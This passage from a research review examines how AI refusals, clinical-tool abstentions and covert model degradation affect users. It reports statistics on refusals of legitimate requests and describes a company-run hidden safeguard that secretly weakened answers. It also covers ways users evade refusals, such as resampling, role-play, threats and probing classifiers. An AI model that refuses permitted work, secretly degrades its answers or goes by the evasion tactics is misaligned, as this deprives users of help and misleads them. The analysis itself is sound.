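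Redirection also offers related information, but it includes an explicit refusal, and participants liked it less than partial compliance. Partial compliance may therefore appeal to people partly because it lacks that explicit refusal. The experiment cannot confirm this, since the two kinds of reply also differed in how much information they gave the user. A reply can openly withhold something and still be useful. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected from 16 models, 90% were explicit, and 39% also included some safer information or guidance.

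### Refusals in the course of longer use

A single exchange can't show whether people learn to recognise a disguised refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied people who use chatbots for mental health support, often over many conversations. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

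The users distinguished "hard" refusals, which are plain stock messages, from "soft" ones, in which the chatbot changes the subject within an otherwise normal reply. One user thought soft refusals might feel gentler to a newcomer but called them "camouflaged". This user had come to prefer hard refusals because they show that something in the message triggered the system. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that the high ratings for partial compliance might not last among people who use a tool every day.

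Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five phases: the user's expectations, the moment the refusal is triggered, its wording, any referral to other help, and what happens afterwards. Problems in one phase can carry over into another. Users who had come to think of the chatbot as a friend felt betrayed when it refused, whatever the wording. Both groups wanted developers to explain a chatbot's limits before people came to depend on it. Developers of professional tools could do the same, so that a security team whose assistant would refuse malware analysis could arrange for another tool before an attack began.

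A stated reason can also show that the system misunderstood the request. One user had been chatting about how alcohol was more tiring with age, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice, which the user hadn't asked for. Users said they would rather the chatbot asked what they meant before refusing. The professionals described a similar practice in their own work. When clinicians hear talk of suicide, they ask about plans, means and past attempts, and adjust their response to the answers.

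Many of the refusals ended by recommending professional help. The professionals generally supported this as cautious, although one compared getting only a crisis number to having the AI hang up. One user who was told to see a doctor felt "infantilized". The same advice would be useless to a psychiatrist with a question about a drug interaction, because the psychiatrist is already the professional it recommends.

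Survey participants rated the effects of refusals described in short scenarios, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals averaged 4.07 and the users 3.64. Both figures are near the midpoint, the sample was small, and the scenarios came from news reports and online discussions that mostly describe bad experiences. The professionals were also judging refusals of other people's requests, so their answers are evidence of what clinicians think is good for patients and don't show how clinicians react when a tool refuses to help with their own work.

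### What people do next

After a refusal, a professional can reword the request, drop the task, do it unaided, use another tool or complain. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured some of these responses among general users, using public logs of conversations with 15 language models between 2023 and mid-2025. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. In the logs, a GPT-4 Turbo model received one request, for a story based on the film *Encanto*, ten times; it refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev compared conversations that opened with very similar requests, which separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request.

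People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, which can make refusals seem to drive away more users than they do. For one older model, Koala-13b, before adjustment, users appeared to be 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but the adjusted estimate was 3 points and not statistically significant.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 samples, each covering one model and one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points, or between a quarter and a half in relative terms. The other six samples showed no clear effect. With one GPT-4 Turbo model, short refusals reduced the likelihood of another message by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. This fits the finding that people dislike bare refusals, but a long refusal doesn't necessarily contain a useful reason.

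Users who continued the conversation after a refusal most often reworded or repeated their request. Kireyev used a language model to classify 3,046 messages sent after refusals. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal with tactics such as role-play or threats. The remaining 22% included changes of topic, thanks and complaints. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer.

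These shares leave out everyone who stopped writing, which is common even after a successful answer. Those people may have dropped the task, done it by hand, opened another tool or pasted the same request into a new chat. The logs do not show which of these happened. This matters because dropping a security check leaves a possible fault unexamined, while doing it by hand may only take longer.

Repeating a request unchanged can work when refusals are partly random. In one GPT-3.5 sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending one made the model generate a new reply, which often contained what it had just refused to give. If a model refuses a request with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one answer in *k* attempts is:

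1 − *p*^*k*

If a tool refuses a question 90% of the time, seven attempts give a 52% chance of at least one answer. Two engineers with the same question could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what the tool allows, only because one of them tried more times. This calculation does not apply to a filter that blocks the same text every time.

Rewording a request can also change the question. The network engineer might delete the most suspicious line from the break-in log and get a confident analysis of an incomplete record. Adding a professional justification might not help either, since the student defenders were refused more often when they said their work was authorised.

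Giving a wrong reason for a refusal can be worse than giving none. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a chat in which a model refused to collect data from a website. The stated reasons were ethics and OpenAI's policies, but the real obstacle was that the model had no internet access. A programmer who believed the stated reasons might abandon a legitimate task without realizing that they could ask the model for a script and run it themselves.

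There is less evidence on whether people switch to another AI tool after a refusal. One of the six users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals and found it somewhat helpful, but less in-depth than they wanted. A professional who switches may be breaking an employer's rules, for instance by pasting patient notes into a personal account. Neither the interviews nor the chat logs can show how often this happens. A hospital could learn more by checking whether visits to unapproved AI services rise in the minutes after its own tool refuses a request.

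People can abandon a tool after very few failures. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments, and three or fewer preceded 90%. Those failures were conversational breakdowns in general, not refusals specifically, and they may not have caused the customers to leave. Early abandonment would matter for professionals because a tool's limits can change without notice. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 began refusing some material on medication abortion in September 2025 with no announcement. Limits can also loosen, and a clinician who has stopped asking about a subject will not notice.

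### From satisfaction to error

Participants in these experiments preferred false answers to refusals and disguised omissions to acknowledged ones, so satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. The studies by Wester and colleagues, Nahar and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all report what people thought of a refusal, but not whether they then made more or fewer mistakes. None of the three was designed around professionals doing their own work.

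The experiments may also have understated the value of giving reasons. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues could only rate each reply before moving on to the next, so a reason could make them feel better but couldn't help them get an answer. In real work, a physician who reads "I found conflicting information" could look up the disagreement, and one who reads "I found too little" could supply more documents. If the reason is a policy, the physician could apply for verified access or ask a colleague. Results for one kind of reason may not apply to the others.

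Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians left more conditions untreated when they knew the AI tool had abstained. This finding is more relevant here, but the study did not compare abstentions with and without a reason.

A direct test would give professionals a realistic task, have the tool refuse some requests with a reason and others without, and count the errors. If professionals made a mistake in 20% of refused cases without a reason and 15% with one, researchers would need about 900 refused cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With two refusals of the same kind per person, that would require about 900 professionals, and somewhat more because errors by the same person tend to be correlated. Jabbour and colleagues had 259. Doubling the refusals per person would halve the number of people required, but at four refusals in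 18 replies, giving a reason no longer clearly improved satisfaction, so the study might miss a benefit of giving reasons.

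## What happens when a tool withholds part of its advice

Some tools abstain on part of a question but answer the rest. Developers build them with a method called selective prediction, hoping that withholding wrong predictions will keep people from being misled by them.

### How selective prediction works

In the earlier example of the physician with the breathless patient, the model first computes a score for each possible cause: 72 for pneumonia, 48 for heart failure and 12 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A rule then determines whether showing each score is likely to help. A simple rule of this kind withholds every score between 40 and 60, because a model tends to be least reliable near the middle of its scale. The physician sees the scores for pneumonia and COPD, but a notice that the tool defers replaces the heart failure score.

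Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, applied a rule of this kind to photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. They tried many pairs of cut-off points and chose the pair that made the model and human most accurate together while keeping the human workload acceptable. This deferred about 1% of the photographs to a human. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the rule picked out the hard ones. Other developers train a separate program to predict whether the person or the model would do better on each case.

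In the wildlife system, the model handles the remaining 99% of photographs without human help. With a decision-support tool, the physician still makes every decision, and the rule only controls which predictions appear on the screen.

### The assumption behind the simulations

Most evaluations of selective prediction are simulations. For a system that settles some cases itself, researchers calculate:

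expected accuracy = (share kept × model's accuracy on kept cases) + (share deferred × people's accuracy on deferred cases)

The last figure usually comes from people working without the tool, so the result holds only if a deferral notice doesn't change how people decide.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used stored readings of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had made with and without AI help. For each finding, the system chose whether to use the model, the unaided radiologists or the AI-assisted ones. It reached 97.5% accuracy while passing 38% of cases to humans, compared with about 92% for any of the three alone. But the radiologists had made their readings before the system existed, so none of them was reacting to a deferral. The researchers also had to pool several radiologists' readings into one, so the human readings in the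 calculation don't represent any individual doctor.

### What clinicians did when the tool deferred

Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption using the cases of 45 real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish which of the three causes were present. The standard treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The 259 clinicians came from nine US states, had a median of five years in practice and nearly all worked in hospital medicine. After treating three patients unaided, 125 clinicians saw every score for the next six. The other 134 saw the deferral message, which gave no reason, in place of potentially harmful scores.

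The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could withhold the 28 of 135 predictions on which the model did worst, with an average accuracy of 10%. A real hospital would have to estimate which predictions were likely to be wrong. Using known diagnoses let the researchers study clinicians' reactions to the notice separately from the quality of the rule for withholding predictions.

The table gives the results as percentages. Both groups saw the 107 predictions in the lower half.

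| Predictions | Outcome | No tool | All scores shown | Worst scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, mostly wrong | Correct treatment decisions | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| | Needed treatments missed | 31 | 41 | 42 |
| | Unnecessary treatments given | 40 | 55 | 41 |
| 107, mostly right | Correct treatment decisions | 76 | 81 | 83 |
| | Needed treatments missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| | Unnecessary treatments given | 23 | 17 | 16 |

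Wrong scores led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatments and to miss more necessary ones. When the tool withheld those scores, unnecessary treatments fell back to their level without the tool, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. Of 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 31 untreated when they worked alone and 42 when the tool withheld its scores, an increase of 11 errors of omission.

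The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for missed treatments runs from 22% to 42% without the tool and from 31% to 53% after an abstention. The difference in missed treatments is still statistically significant, but the 7-point gap in accuracy between working alone and working with the abstaining tool is not. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each outcome, so the rows aren't exactly consistent. Error rates of 41% and 42% would imply an accuracy of about 58%, not 55%.

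### When the exchange is worth making

Withholding wrong scores is clearly better than showing them to clinicians, because it avoids 14 unnecessary treatments per 100 with almost no increase in missed ones. Compared with having no tool, however, the withheld cases had 11 more missed treatments and no fewer unnecessary ones, so any benefit has to come from the scores that the tool does show. On those, missed treatments fell by 4 points and unnecessary ones by 7, though only the fall in unnecessary treatments was statistically significant.

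Whether such a tool leaves more patients untreated therefore depends on where its abstentions fall. Let *w* be the share of conditions needing treatment on which the tool abstains. Per 100 such conditions, the change in missed treatments compared with no tool is:

11*w* − 4(1 − *w*) = 15*w* − 4

The change is zero when *w* is about 0.27. The tool withheld 21% of its predictions in the experiment, so it would have prevented slightly more omissions than it caused if the conditions needing treatment were evenly spread.

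Real rules may well exceed 27%, because many models are least certain about disease. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a similar pattern for images of the digestive tract. In one test, keeping only the 25% of images on which the model was most certain raised its accuracy from 68% to 85%, mainly because the model was good at recognising normal images. Most of the abnormalities still to be found were in the 75% left to the experts.

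Suppose 300 of 1,000 breathless patients have pneumonia, and the tool abstains on 40% of those 300 and on 10% of the other 700. If the rates from the experiment applied, the abstentions would leave 13 more patients with pneumonia untreated and the visible scores would leave 7 fewer untreated, a net increase of 6. About 43 fewer patients would receive antibiotics they didn't need.

That exchange is worthwhile if an untreated pneumonia does less than about seven times the harm of an unnecessary course of antibiotics. This might be true for mildly ill patients whom the team will examine again the next morning, but not for patients with severe bacterial pneumonia, for whom a delay can be fatal. If the non-significant 4-point benefit is not real, the tool would leave 13 more patients untreated and the break-even ratio would drop to about three. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may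 do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, and they advise against making selective prediction a default safety measure.

### Why clinicians may have undertreated

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the disease was absent, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the diagnoses with visible scores may have come to mind more easily (availability bias), so that clinicians gave too little weight to the one without a score.

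Clinicians may have taken a missing score as an all-clear, or a diagnosis the tool did show may have competed with the withheld one. Either would make them less likely to diagnose the withheld condition, and their diagnoses did move that way. They missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% without the tool, and wrongly diagnosed 21% of those that were absent, compared with 28% without it. An experiment that withheld all three scores could help separate the explanations. The tool would then show no competing diagnosis, so if clinicians still undertreated, they would more likely be taking missing scores as an all-clear.

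The diagnosis figures also make the main finding less secure. The researchers had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome, and it was only slightly lower with the abstaining tool (62%) than without it (63%). Neither of the shifts in diagnosis was statistically significant. Omissions increased significantly only in the treatment decisions, which is a reason to repeat the study before basing policy on it.

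Clinicians' training and experience may matter too, but the study was too small to test differences between subgroups. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points of accuracy when they saw wrong scores, and physicians lost 10. Withholding the scores brought the first group back to within 5 points of its unaided accuracy, but physicians regained only 2 points. After an abstention, missed treatments rose by 10 points in one group and 11 in the other.

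The difference by experience looks larger. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% when the tool abstained. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35% to 37%. But nearly half of the difference between these increases comes from the experienced group's higher starting rate rather than from what its members did after an abstention. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. A hospital therefore can't assume from these figures that the problem will disappear as its staff get used to the tool.

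The study has other limitations. Clinicians face less pressure in a 20-minute online survey than on a ward, and about nine in ten participants worked in academic hospitals. Because of an error in case selection, some participants also saw the same patient twice, first without the tool and later with it. They could have remembered their first decision, which would have made the tool's effect look smaller. The researchers repeated the analysis without the second encounters and found no effect on the results.

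No group in the study had scores withheld without notice, so the comparison with unaided work can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of seeing scores for the other two conditions.

### What the notice tells the person

The wildlife experiment does separate the parts of a message. Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs, without telling them that the system had deferred all 80. Participants saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

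Participants were 58.4% accurate with no message and 61.9% accurate when they read only that the model had deferred. Judging from the published averages, they were about 59% accurate when they saw both the deferral notice and the model's prediction, and between 56% and 57% accurate when they saw only the prediction. The researchers think the deferral notice may have signalled that a photograph was difficult and made people look harder. The predictions did more harm than good because people tended to struggle with the same photographs as the model. Seeing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model got wrong, where participants were often unsure and open to influence, and raised it by 5.1 points on those the model got right, where many would have answered correctly anyway.

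So a bare notice helped lay people looking for animals, while clinicians who got one missed more treatments. The number of questions in each task could explain this. The wildlife participants had one question per photograph, so a deferral left no other advice on the screen, whereas the clinicians had three questions and could still see scores for the others. The measures also differ, because the wildlife comparison uses overall accuracy, which can rise even if people miss more animals. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images also did better when they knew of the deferral, but Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data or levels of expertise.

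Deferral can influence people even without a notice, by changing the mix of cases they see. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 lay participants to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but 62% when nine in ten were. After a long run of identical answers, they seem to have doubted that the run could continue and switched to a wrong answer. A radiologist whose tool defers mainly one kind of case might do the same, but the chest X-ray results don't show that this would happen. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, the rarer class would still make up only about 15% of the deferred ones.

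### Adding a reason

Users can be told in advance why a tool will sometimes withhold advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) told one group of online participants that an AI adviser would give advice only when it was likely to be useful. The adviser then gave none on two of eight personal finance decisions, chosen at random, and displayed the message "No advice available." A second group received advice every time. All the advice was sound. The researchers compared how often the 455 participants switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

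Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 53% accepted the later advice if the adviser had sometimes been silent, compared with 38% if it had not. Among the rest, acceptance was 68% if the adviser had sometimes been silent and 73% if it had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The self-rated experts also found the sometimes-silent adviser less tiring, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted, so the result has more to do with how skilled people think they are than with how skilled they are.

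Occasionally withholding advice may therefore keep confident users willing to listen, which could reduce under-reliance and perhaps abandonment. If the adviser is sometimes wrong, that willingness could increase over-reliance. The experiment also had no group that experienced the silences without being told the policy, so it can't show the effect of the explanation.

Another approach is to give the person reasons that bear on the case. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, object that deferral leaves experts without help on the decisions the system identifies as risky. They propose that the tool supply guidance and leave the conclusion to the expert. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) develops a similar idea and reports better decisions in a simulated scenario, with a larger user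 study still to come.

In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) tested a language model's guidance on 20 biomedical researchers, none of them a spine specialist. The participants judged from written scan reports whether a patient's spinal canal or nerve openings had narrowed, using the 30 cases about which the model was least certain. A participant who disagreed with the model saw its best reason for the diagnosis, its best reason against, its conclusion and a probability, and could then change the answer. All 20 became more accurate, and whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right.

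This is encouraging, but the participants saw the model's conclusion along with its reasons, so the tool had not really abstained. No participants saw the conclusion alone, so it is unclear how much the reasons helped. The guidance was also about the patient's condition and did not explain why the system had deferred. A notice such as "the X-ray is too blurred to assess for pneumonia" would give that reason without favouring either diagnosis, and would make it harder to mistake the missing advice for an all-clear. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

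## Hidden weakening and changes of model

A clinician who reads "the model defers to you" at least knows which judgement the tool has left to them. When a tool is secretly weakened or its model is changed without notice, the user gets no such cue.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement listed three kinds of request that would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic promised to tell users each time. A fourth restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card. In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure that trains large language models or designing chips for machine learning.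 Users would not see when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic gave three examples of how it would weaken the answers. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves. The passage included an estimate of how often this would happen but not of how much worse the answers would be. According to the revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model.

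Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted several critics who objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do so. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, saw the secrecy as much of the problem. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and asked why requests about AI research were not filtered visibly too.

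According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic apologised late the next evening for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but said that these requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

### The argument over hidden safeguards

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Willison reproduced. With the implicit steps filled in, the reasoning is:

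1. People who want to evade a visible safeguard can send many versions of a request and see which ones it stops.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to cover many requests that merely resemble the harmful ones, and it takes time to build.
3. The more it covers, the more harmless requests it stops.
4. A hidden safeguard gives evaders little to learn from, so it can be narrow.
5. Hiding the safeguard therefore lets the company release the model sooner and disturb fewer legitimate users.

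Good evidence shows that people can probe visible safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay critical of the policy, cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly improves prompts based on whether Anthropic's classifier flags them. Such a search is much harder if the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer. One reader of the essay replied that a state-backed laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers. Another doubted this, because a laboratory that had never seen the model's full performance would have nothing to compare them with. The essay also asks why, if hidden safeguards work better, Anthropic didn't use them for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous.

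Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. One reader of the essay was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. But the problem seems to have been largely temporary. By September Anthropic measured few false positives in this category even though the safeguard was now visible, so hiding it had mainly saved time.

Critics mainly argue that users cannot correct for a hidden weakness. After a visible block, an engineer can reword the request, use another tool or check the substitute model's answer more carefully. An engineer who unknowingly gets a weakened answer has no reason to do any of these, and cannot report a safeguard that was triggered by mistake. The essay argues that such reports had helped Anthropic make its earlier safeguards more precise. Without them, the company could also widen a hidden safeguard unnoticed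 by outsiders.

Hidden weakening can also affect people whose answers are never weakened. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary that accepts Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work, argues that it would be far worse for 3% of queries to come under suspicion than for 0.3% to trigger a visible switch. Those figures are illustrative, but the commentary also reports conversations with many of its author's friends in AI safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. The safeguard thus caused under-reliance, which could become abandonment, even though it may never have affected their work.

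Anthropic's argument is about how many answers get worse, and by that measure a narrow hidden safeguard may well have been the less harmful option. Critics object that it leaves many more users wondering whether their own answers were weakened. The critics' concern matters more for a professional deciding whether to act on an answer, because an estimate for all traffic does not show which answers are weak.

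The commentary also notes that every AI company's training makes its models hold back on some subjects in ways users can't see. But a weakness built in by training is present whenever anyone tests the model on that subject, while Anthropic's safeguard changed the model only when a classifier flagged a request. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could aim such changes at one demographic group, or even one person, and that outsiders would find them very hard to detect. It adds that the safeguard plausibly conflicted with the rule in Claude's constitution against passing off a weakened answer as a full one. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to make such changes without disclosing them, and that they apply their published rules to the whole system as well as to the model inside it.

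### How unmarked answers lead to errors

Suppose a tool is normally right 95% of the time, but a tenth of its answers are weakened and right only 70% of the time. An engineer has time to check 200 of 1,000 answers and finds every error in those. If the weakened answers are unmarked, the engineer can only spread the checks evenly. If they are marked, the engineer can check all 100 of them and 100 of the ordinary ones.

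| Answers | Number | Errors | Errors found, unmarked | Errors found, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| Weakened | 100 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 15 | 35 |

With the same effort, the engineer misses 60 errors in one case and 40 in the other.

Without a mark on weakened answers, it can also seem reasonable to check nothing. If a check takes ten minutes and a missed error wastes two hours, checking saves time only when more than 8.3% of answers are wrong. The tool's overall error rate is 7.5%, so an engineer who can't tell the answers apart would sensibly check none and miss all 75 errors in 1,000 answers. With a mark, the same engineer would check the 100 weakened answers, where the error rate is 30%, and miss only the 45 errors in the rest. A disclosure in a system card might help the engineer decide how much to check, but not which answers to check.

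An engineer who kept a tally of errors would be slow to detect the problem. Even knowing that the tool should be right 95% of the time, the engineer would need to check about 670 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 92.5%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Anthropic's safeguard affected far less than a tenth of traffic. At 0.03%, with the same invented accuracies, it would add less than one error per 10,000 answers. But Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of traffic and sent all the affected requests, about 30% of their answers would be weakened. The share would be smaller if they were heavy users, as AI developers probably are. A few engineering teams could have encountered the safeguard daily, though most doctors and lawyers never would have.

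### What a fallback marks and what it leaves unmarked

According to Anthropic's current documentation, fallbacks are visible, though more so in some places than others. The company's own apps announce each switch, and the model picker then stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

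In applications that other companies build on Claude, a blocked request by default produces a refusal and no substitute answer. If the developer has turned on fallback, the application receives an answer from another model, along with that model's name and a marker at the point of handover that identifies both models and the category of the refusal. The developer decides whether to show any of this information to the user.

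Some answers from the weaker model carry no handover marker. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system keeps a record of which model took over and can send later messages in the same conversation straight to it. The answers to those messages include the weaker model's name but no marker, because no model refused the messages. Suppose the network engineer asks one question that triggers a fallback and then nine harmless ones within the hour. The weaker model may answer all ten, but an application that shows a notice only when it receives a marker will show it once. The stronger model may also answer some of the later questions, because the routing isn't guaranteed. Showing the model's name beside every answer would solve both problems.

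A handover can also happen in the middle of an answer. If the application displays text as the model generates it, the weaker model continues from the text already on the screen. The application receives the stronger model's name at the start of the response, and if it never updates that name, it will attribute the whole answer to the stronger model.

How much accuracy a fallback costs depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 88% for Mythos 5, the version without the relevant safeguards. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with a fallback to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. If Fable matched Mythos's average in the other 79.1%, its score in the attempts with a fallback was:

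(84.3 − 0.791 × 88) / 0.209 ≈ 70%

Opus 4.8, the substitute, scored 82.7% on the whole test, so its general ability doesn't explain a figure this low. The tasks that triggered the classifier may have been harder, or changing models partway through a task may have hurt performance. Either way, an engineer would have good reason to check marked answers more carefully than they would based on the two models' overall scores.

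### Switching between models at OpenAI

OpenAI's ChatGPT began choosing between models for its users when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Some users found the automatic choice opaque and suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. OpenAI then let users choose a mode, but it still switched them to a smaller model once they had used up their weekly allowance of the slower "Thinking" mode. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* concluded that AI companies should give users control over the model or at least show them which one is answering.

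The following month OpenAI tested a system that switched models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that switching happened message by message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users therefore had to suspect a switch before they could confirm it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the switching off at the time. OpenAI said it had designed the substitute models to handle such topics with extra care, so the switch was not necessarily a weakening. But a psychiatrist asking about a suicidal patient might have received answers from two models in one conversation without knowing it.

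A closer parallel to Anthropic's case came in February 2026, in a tool for professional programmers. OpenAI's safety system rerouted requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that legitimate developers might be affected. When OpenAI published that page, only a test version of its command-line program notified users of the switch, and the company promised notices in its other programs within days. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user reported that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 named in them. OpenAI did not set out to hide these switches as Anthropic had, but a programmer who received no notice was in much the same position.

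### Whether people notice a change of model

That programmer noticed a change in speed, which is a poor guide to quality. The reader who was switched while checking a preprint thought the substitute model's work was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice. Another reader of the same essay noticed a difference because Opus did not recognise a technical term that Fable understood. People who post about a switch have usually discovered it, so we can't tell from their accounts how many others didn't notice one.

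In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested this more systematically by asking people recruited online to match historical portraits using a facial recognition tool. For each of eight portraits, the tool used either a model from 2017 or one from 2021, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. They had difficulty noticing when the model changed, even though the changes affected their behaviour and performance. The researchers had expected them to notice from the number of results and the speed. The researchers also followed ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs, who could switch between the two models themselves.

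People can adapt to a lasting drop in quality without necessarily knowing its cause. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the AI's advice became worse partway through. Players' performance fell sharply, then partly recovered over the ten trials after the change. Hidden weakening would be harder to adapt to if it affected scattered requests, because users would still get good answers in between. The chess experiment did not test clinicians, lawyers, financial analysts or engineers at work.

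The substitute's style may not reveal the change either. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model taking over a conversation comes to resemble the one it replaced, most strongly at the start of a reply. The study also used a program to simulate the user's messages. Attempts to detect a handover from those messages scored between 0.49 and 0.52, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Organisations can test a service statistically instead of relying on their staff's impressions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that sends each prompt once to the service and many times to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's. Over many prompts, the ranks should be evenly spread if the service is using the advertised model. The hard case, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), is a provider that substitutes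 another model for only a small share of requests, since most of the evidence then looks normal. The rank test also needs a trusted copy, which auditors can obtain for models whose weights are public. Ordinary customers had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to compare with the one they were using.

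## How clinicians use unexplained predictions

Doctors may see only a score or a label from a diagnostic tool, even when their hospital knows exactly which model it runs. Researchers have observed clinicians both following and disregarding such outputs. In one experiment, radiologists adopted a tool's wrong labels for mammograms they were examining themselves. In two departments of an American hospital, radiologists opened a tool's result for each patient but seldom acted on it. None of these tools gave reasons, so opacity alone doesn't determine whether clinicians rely on a tool too much or ignore it. Their response seems to depend a good deal on whether they already have their own view and whether they have the time and means to check the output.

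### Following a wrong label

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

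| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

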